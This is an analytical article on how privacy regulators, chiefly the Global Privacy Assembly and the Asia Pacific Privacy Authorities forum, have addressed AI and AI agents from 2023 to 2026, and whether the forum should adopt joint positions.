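At the Brussels meeting in November 2026, the members adopted a resolution on agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. An ordinary chatbot can suggest a flight, but an agent can also book and pay for it. *Reflections from the 47th Global Privacy Assembly in Seoul*, an article by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes agentic AI as a strong focus of the 2025 meeting. *AI and Education*, by the French authority CNIL, confirms that the resolution was adopted, but it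 concentrates on another resolution and does not give the sponsors or demands of the one on agents.

The problems that regulators face with agents are clearer in Korea, where the privacy commission was preparing its own guidance. In September 2026 Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the technology university KAIST, presented a survey of fifteen organisations in Korea and abroad that develop or use AI. 최 (2026) reported in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야* that the organisations generally had a person give final approval before an agent made a payment, changed personal data, sent data outside or altered access rights.

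They were less sure about the law. The most common area of legal uncertainty, named by eight of the fifteen, was the status and responsibility of the different companies involved. Seven were concerned about how much of a user's authority an agent may exercise. Six mentioned the storage and deletion of conversation records and long-term memory, and six mentioned the purposes for which an agent may use information it has generated or combined.

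Suppose a recruitment agency turns the chatbot from the earlier example into an agent that reads profiles, ranks candidates and sends messages through an outside email service. If the agent sends the physiotherapist's medical history to a clinic, it is difficult to say whether the model's developer, the recruitment agency or the email service is at fault. Kim argued that guidance should say in advance how these parties share responsibility and which tasks an agent may complete without approval. Some organisations in the survey already used a separate system, rather than the model, to control the model's access to personal data. The Korean commission planned to publish its guide by the end of 2026.

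The resolution on AI in education contains eleven principles and six commitments. The first principle makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration, and others cover automated decisions, procurement and the rights of children, guardians and teachers. In one commitment, the members emphasise the need for a legal framework on the use of AI in education. In 2023 and 2025, by contrast, they mainly argued that existing laws already applied. CNIL chairs the Assembly's working group on digital education. The members also adopted texts on privacy-enhancing technologies and on data protection in the fight against money laundering.

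### Do the resolutions add anything to existing law?

The Future of Privacy Forum calls the principles in the training data resolution "familiar" and traces them to the OECD's privacy principles and the earlier Fair Information Practice Principles. It does not mean this as a complaint, and it adds that the members described some of the principles in ways specific to AI training. But the remark supports the objection that the resolution adds no legal duties. The resolution is non-binding, so the chatbot's developer must have a legal basis only if national law already requires one, and the physiotherapist has the same legal rights as before.

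Bermuda's regulator, PrivCom, which co-sponsored the training data resolution, sees more value in it, calling it "a powerful call" for the lawful, fair and transparent handling of the data used in AI training. On this view the repetition is useful because developers can no longer plausibly claim that they may freely collect public profiles, or that privacy law does not apply to AI until a parliament passes a special statute. This seems a fair defence of the 2023 text, which came when few regulators had worked on generative AI. It is a weaker defence of a second resolution with much the same principles, although the passages on reuse and extraction from models did add some detail.

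The members' record on enforcement is harder to defend. In 2025 they noted their "constrained resources" compared with the companies they supervise. They called for coordinated enforcement in 2023 and again in 2025, without saying what the first call had achieved.

Small regulators may still benefit from the work around a resolution. Brent Homan, Guernsey's data protection commissioner and a new member of the Assembly's Executive Committee, said that international networks give his office early insight into risks and access to expertise, as reported in Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). Korea's commission designed a session for the Brussels meeting on the role of privacy authorities in the age of AI, where it planned to propose ways to help regulators in emerging countries, according to 방 (2026), in *개보위, 글로벌 프라이버시 리더십 발휘*. People such as the physiotherapist benefit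 only indirectly.

Outside the Assembly, Min argues in *The ADM moment*, an article for the IAPP, that privacy law will govern AI agents more than AI-specific statutes will. Two of Min's examples come from jurisdictions whose regulators belong to APPA. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information to make, or substantially contribute to, decisions with significant effects on people. From 1 January 2027, California will enforce rules requiring businesses that automate significant decisions to give notice beforehand, explain the outcome and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human.

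## What the Asia Pacific forum does about AI

APPA adopts no common policy positions and issues no resolutions, according to a 2022 briefing by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The same briefing describes an association of French-speaking privacy authorities that does pass resolutions, although it had not met since 2019. APPA's practice does not seem to have changed since the briefing. Its members discussed AI at every forum from late 2023 to mid-2026, but APPA does not appear to have issued a statement or guidance on generative AI in its own name.

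The forum came closest to a joint position on AI in June 2023, at its 59th meeting in Mexico City. The regulators there warned technology companies and organisations using AI to comply with existing privacy law, according to *Privacy regulators seek to work together to address AI issues*, a press release from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner. The release contains no agreed text and does not say which authorities supported the warning. *OPC participates in meeting of Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities* (2023), the account by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, covers topics including employee surveillance and an investigation of the retailer Home Depot, but does not mention a warning about AI. The regulators probably agreed on the warning in discussion without adopting a joint text.

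Two weeks later, the privacy regulators of the G7 countries published a written statement on generative AI. They told developers to build privacy into their products from the start and to document their choices in a privacy impact assessment (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2023). Canada and Japan belong to both the G7 and the Asia Pacific forum. When the Assembly's members adopted their own resolution that October, they expressly welcomed the G7 statement (Global Privacy Assembly, 2023). The forum's discussion in Mexico City had not given them a 2023 text of that kind to welcome.

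### How a forum works

The Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities (APPA) normally hold one forum a year in person and one online. The communiqué from the 64th forum, held in Macao in November 2025, shows the usual pattern. The first morning was for members only. Singapore reported as secretariat, the chairs of the communications and technology working groups described their groups' activities, and members gave news from their jurisdictions. In the afternoon, observers from other privacy authorities joined them to discuss AI and cross-border data transfers. Academics and company representatives, including a legal director from Huawei, joined the last session of the day. On the second day, other privacy networks reported on their work.

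The working groups could in principle produce common guidance. In 2023, Singapore reported that the technology group was working on anonymisation, which is relevant to AI training. Members jointly support an annual campaign, Privacy Awareness Week, but each can run it in its own way. In 2026, the Hong Kong authority's theme was the slogan of its thirtieth anniversary, "Protecting Privacy, Embracing Innovation", according to PCPD's *Privacy Awareness Week 2026* (2026).

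The communiqué is the main public document that the members approve together. They discuss a draft on the first day and approve it for release on the second, so they could include a position on AI if they wanted one. In practice, the communiqués mostly list the topics, speakers and participants.

One apparent exception is the Tokyo forum of November 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted declaration on proactive approaches to privacy regulation following APPA Forum* reports that members adopted a declaration and agreed to work towards a unified framework for data protection, but the regulators' own accounts do not support this. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner Dufresne concludes participation at the 62nd Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities Forum* (2024) refers only to a joint communiqué, in which members "acknowledged the need for proactive approaches to privacy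 regulation" and shared strategies for cooperation. That sentence does not mention AI, and it looks like standard wording because it appears word for word in the communiqué of the Sydney forum a year earlier.

### AI on the agenda, 2023 to 2026

| Forum | Place and date | Host | Members attending | Main items on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60th | Sydney, 30 November–1 December 2023 | Australia | 18 | AI policies, in members' reports |
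| 61st | Online, 19–20 June 2024 | British Columbia | 20 | AI at work, synthetic data, Hong Kong's AI framework |
| 62nd | Tokyo, 26–27 November 2024 | Japan | 17 | Panel on governing AI in the region |
| 63rd | Online, 11–12 June 2025 | New Zealand | 14 | Hong Kong's checklist on generative AI and its compliance checks |
| 64th | Macao, 24–25 November 2025 | Macao | 15 | The role of privacy authorities in the era of AI |
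| 65th | Hong Kong, 16–17 June 2026 | Hong Kong | Not given (over 100 delegates) | Roundtable on AI agents |

AI has become more prominent over this period. The Sydney communiqué in Queensland Office of the Information Commissioner's *The 60th APPA Forum* (2023) lists it last of seven themes. Attendees could discuss AI at length at an event afterwards run by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which had also organised the 2018 workshop at Google. Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner Dufresne joins Asia Pacific counterparts* (2023) shows that Canada's commissioner spoke on generative AI at that event, not at the forum itself.

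At the 61st forum, members heard a recorded talk on AI in the workplace by a commissioner of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Khaled El Emam, a professor at the University of Ottawa, led a panel on AI and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) (Queensland Office of the Information Commissioner's *The 61st APPA Forum*, 2024). Hong Kong also presented a framework for organisations that buy and use AI systems. It contains recommendations for complying with Hong Kong's privacy law (PCPD's *Telling a Good Hong Kong Story*, 2024), so other members would need to adapt it before using it.

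The PCPD reported that Hong Kong's commissioner discussed AI governance in Tokyo with regulators and academics from California, the United States, Japan, Korea and Singapore. Seven months later, at the 63rd forum, Hong Kong presented its checklist for employers whose staff use generative AI (PCPD's *Telling a Good China Story Telling a Good Hong Kong Story*, 2025). The presentation evidently did not attract co-authors for the similar checklist that Hong Kong had proposed to the Assembly's AI working group.

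The 65th forum dealt most directly with a new kind of AI, the AI agent. Experts spoke about the privacy risks of agents and China's regulation of emerging AI, and then Hong Kong and Singapore led a roundtable on whether existing privacy frameworks are sufficient for agents. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Hosts the 65th Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities Forum* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid" but does not report an answer. No public account of a second forum in 2026 seems to exist yet.

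Smaller groups made more concrete agreements. During the Hong Kong meeting, the host signed cooperation agreements with Korea, the Philippines and Singapore, partly to address the privacy problems that AI causes (PCPD, 2026). These bilateral agreements do not commit APPA. Korea's commission also announced a working group on the illegal distribution of personal information. Digital Policy Alert's *Asia-Pacific data protection authorities launched working group* attributes the launch to the region's authorities, but lists the measure as still under deliberation.

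### The link to the Assembly's resolutions

The Sydney forum took place six weeks after the Assembly adopted its resolution on generative AI, and the Macao forum two months after it adopted those on training data and human oversight. Representatives of the Assembly gave updates at both forums, as did its AI working group in Macao. These updates may well have covered the new resolutions, but neither communiqué mentions the resolutions or how members intend to apply them. The communiqués also contain no sign that members prepared a common position for the Assembly's next meeting.

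The June forum would be the natural place to prepare a draft resolution. In 2026 it ended almost eight weeks before the deadline for submitting drafts to the Brussels assembly. The roundtable was on AI agents, which became the subject of a Brussels resolution, and Philippe Dufresne, the Assembly's chair, gave a talk on privacy and AI at the open session. Members could easily have discussed a draft in private, but the host did not mention one in its account of the forum.

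APPA has some opportunity to report to the Assembly in turn. The Global Privacy Assembly's draft *Closed Session Agenda* lists the chair of APPA's governance committee as a speaker at the 2023 closed session in Bermuda. He was to share a half-hour slot with speakers from several other networks, which would have left time to summarize APPA's activities but hardly any to negotiate a text.

### Where members sign joint statements

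APPA members that want to take a public position together usually do so outside APPA, mainly through the Assembly's International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group, which Hong Kong co-chairs. In 2023 the group planned to explore cooperation with APPA and other networks (Global Privacy Assembly, 2023), and Hong Kong has regularly reported on the group's work at APPA's forums. Unlike a resolution, a joint statement represents only the authorities that sign it, and those that disagree can decline to sign.

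Data scraping is the automated copying of data from websites. Members of the enforcement group issued a first statement about it in August 2023, and the twelve signatories included Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, New Zealand, Colombia and Mexico. A second statement followed in 2024. Chow reports in *Hong Kong privacy watchdog signs global guiding statement* that Hong Kong and fifteen other authorities signed it amid concern that social media platforms were using people's information to train AI. Hong Kong's commissioner, Ada Chung, said regulators would all agree that platforms should let users opt in or out of data collection. These two options have very different effects, though, because most users never change a default setting.

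The joint statement on trustworthy data governance for AI began outside the Assembly. Korea and Australia joined France, the United Kingdom and Ireland in a declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five Countries Including Korea, England, and France Take Steps*. More authorities had signed by September, when the group presented the statement during the Assembly's meeting in Seoul. The Lawyer Mag's *NZ, 18 others sign joint statement on trustworthy data governance for AI* lists nineteen signatories, six of them in APPA: Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Korea, Macao and New Zealand. Macao signed although it is only an observer in the Assembly. Japan, Singapore and the Philippines are not among the nineteen. CADE Project's *Twenty data protection authorities commit to trustworthy data governance for AI* counts twenty signatories. Their commitments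 include clarifying the legal bases for using data in AI and reducing legal uncertainty for innovators.

**AI-generated images.** In 2026, the enforcement group led a much larger statement on AI systems that produce realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge or consent, as Marketing-Interactive reports. The signatories asked for stronger protections for children. Hong Kong, Canada, Korea, New Zealand and Singapore signed, according to The Standard's *HK privacy watchdog and 60 global counterparts issue joint warning*. Queensland also signed, and its Office of the Information Commissioner puts the total at 61 authorities in *Data protection authorities issue joint statement on AI-generated imagery and privacy concerns* (2026).

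APPA's members don't use the forum to take joint positions on AI and privacy. At least six of them signed each of the statements of 2023, 2025 and 2026, however, so the members are not generally reluctant to take such positions.

### Should the forum remain informal?

APPA's members work under different laws, which is one reason to keep the forum informal. After the 63rd forum, New Zealand's commissioner, Michael Webster, said that there were "several different approaches" to the privacy problems of new technologies and that the forum helped regulators learn from each other's experience (New Zealand Office of the Privacy Commissioner, 2025). A common position would have to be acceptable to all members, and one of them, the FTC, abstained on both of the Assembly's AI resolutions in 2025.

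Regulators may also speak more freely when they don't have to negotiate a text. Suppose Korea's commission is investigating a chatbot that is also popular in New Zealand. In a members-only session, the commission might be able to describe the problems it found before it is ready to accuse the company publicly. This benefit is plausible but hard to measure from outside because the discussions are private.

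Informality also makes it easier to bring in new authorities. A new authority with few staff can learn from the others without first taking a position on questions such as the legal basis for training a model. APPA admitted Malaysia's data protection department as its 21st member in June 2024 and Thailand's data protection office in November 2025. Indonesia's communications ministry and a regulator from Brunei attended the Sydney forum as guests.

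The main drawback is that the public gets very little from the meetings. The communiqués contain no common standards for AI, although Clement Woo, a government official, praised APPA at the Hong Kong forum as a platform where regulators "devise common standards" and coordinate enforcement. A company that wants to offer a chatbot in Sydney, Tokyo and Manila has to read each regulator's guidance or turn to the Assembly's resolutions.

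The differences between members' laws do not fully explain this. Linkomies observes in *Global privacy commissioners adopt resolutions on AI* that the Assembly's size limits consensus on controversial matters, but that its resolutions still carry much weight. APPA has far fewer members to satisfy. Latin American privacy authorities and their Spanish counterpart have also issued joint recommendations on AI, which include impact assessments and anonymisation (JD Supra). The comparison is not exact, because those authorities share more in language and legal tradition than APPA's members do.

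An APPA statement also might not represent the whole region. Mexico, Peru and the FTC attended the forums of late 2023 and June 2024. Neither the FTC nor any Latin American authority is on the attendance lists for the two forums of 2025, so a statement from those meetings would have represented only part of the membership.

APPA could avoid some of these difficulties by issuing statements that only willing members sign, as the Assembly's enforcement group does. But a regional statement would be worth the effort only if it added to what many members have already endorsed in the Assembly, and another list of general principles would add little. It would be more useful to settle a question that the Assembly's resolutions leave open, such as how much a model must improve before a developer can justify training it on personal data.
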